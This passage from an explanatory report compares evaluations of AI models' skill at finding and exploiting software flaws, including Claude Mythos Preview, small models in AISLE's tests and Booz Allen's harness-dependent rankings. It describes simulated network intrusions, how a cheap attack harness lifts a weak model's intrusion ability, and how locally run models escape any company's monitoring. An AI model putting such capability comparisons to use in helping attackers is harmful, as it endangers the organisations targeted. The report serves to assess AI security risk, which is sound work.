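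Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and treated the two skills separately. For exploitation, it combined about 15 sets of cybersecurity tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several older tests.

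The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also reports significant progress on simulated attacks that take many steps. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed one of these simulations in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. The result is a limited guide to real attacks. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* notes that the simulated company networks the model could take over were "small, weakly defended and vulnerable".

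The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and a large increase in searching would turn up more flaws even if the new model were no better than the old ones. Epoch AI could not tell how much more Mythos Preview would find on a fixed budget.

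Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked piece of software for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier AI tools, but those tools had already searched the code, so few flaws may have been left for any model to find. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered.

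### Small models shown the right piece of code

The best-known challenge came from AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding and repairing software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, argued that the valuable part of such work is the system, not the model. AISLE has a commercial interest in this view because its system can use models from several developers. Anthropic has the opposite interest because it sells the model.

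Fort took flaws that Anthropic had credited Mythos Preview with finding, cut out the relevant code and gave it to small, cheap models. All eight models he tested found the main example, a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, including one that used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. Results varied on a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. One model recovered the full explanation, while another classified the code as secure.

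Finding the relevant code was a large part of the original task. The reply *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that Fort gave the models very detailed context, including which code to examine. Fort had disclosed this and wrote that a good harness would isolate the code in the same way. He also wrote that his tests did not show that small models could find and exploit the flaw from start to finish. So the tests show that a small model can do one step once another part of the system has done the earlier ones.

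A follow-up test, suggested by a reader, revealed a more serious weakness. Fort showed six of the models the FreeBSD code before and after its repair, three times each. All six found the flaw in the original every time. Three also reported a flaw in the repaired version every time, and only one was right on every run. If a model gives the same warning about flawed and sound code, the warning is no evidence of a flaw. In a program with 10,000 sound functions and one flawed one, such a model could produce 10,001 warnings, and people or other software would still have to find the real flaw.

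Fort sees this as support for his argument, because the system has to catch the model's mistakes. It also means the small models' perfect detection scores overstated their contribution. He concedes more to Anthropic on exploitation. None of the small models found Mythos Preview's way around a limit on the size of its attack, though several proposed alternatives that nobody tested.

AISLE's full system provides better evidence for Fort's case than the small models do. Fort reports in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that the system found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished its own search, and that FreeBSD confirmed them. Replying to critics in the discussion of *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, he distinguished this record from what he called "toy experiments" with tiny models. But finding flaws that Anthropic missed does not show that a weaker model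 was enough, since AISLE had used a range of models in its work, including Anthropic's. To settle the question, someone would have to run Mythos Preview and a small model in the same harness, on the same whole program and with the same budget, and count the real flaws and false alarms from each.

### A ranking that changed with a harness

Booz Allen published a ranking in August 2026 that came closer to comparing models under equal conditions. It tested 18 models without a supporting harness and gave each one two scores, one for finding flaws in software and one for how far it got in breaking into a realistic company network. Booz Allen checked the second score against the network's own records and averaged the two scores.

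| Model | Finding flaws | Breaking in | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 |
| Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | 13 |

Booz Allen then gave a Claude Sonnet model a harness built for attacks, and with it the model "rivaled" Claude Mythos. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* identifies the model as Sonnet 5, which had ranked 15th, and reports that the harness closed a 67-point gap.

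That description goes beyond the published evidence. Booz Allen gives no scores for the runs with the harness, and it discusses them in terms of completing an intrusion, the half of the test where the gap was 59 points. The report doesn't show that the harness helped Sonnet with the other half, finding new flaws, on which Sonnet had scored zero. Booz Allen also doesn't report a run of Claude Mythos with the same harness, so it compared a weak model with help to a strong model without it. Claude Mythos had also taken control of the network in every attempt when it started with a stolen password, which left little room to measure improvement.

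The result still matters for safety, because testers who set a threshold of 50 on this index would have cleared Sonnet 5, which scored 13, even though an attacker with a fairly simple harness could have used it to complete an intrusion. Models in the "no harness" condition also had tools, since each controlled a real computer and could issue commands to it. Booz Allen concludes that organisations should assess the whole system. The company sells cybersecurity services, and The Next Web notes that it published the ranking alongside a product for disrupting automated attacks, so its warnings warrant the same caution as AISLE's claims.

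Despite that conclusion, Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) still tests models without a harness for its updated ranking. By late October, the ranking covered 30 models, with Claude Opus 5 in first place. Some of the low scores may reflect refusals rather than inability. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 declined to carry out attacks because Booz Allen did not have the special accounts that allow them. In the August tests, one of OpenAI's general models refused a task that a version trained for cybersecurity then carried out.

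The Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash runs on its users' own computers, so no company can monitor what they do with it or stop them from attaching a harness. Its score of 70 for breaking into the network without a harness is therefore a lower bound on what those users could achieve.
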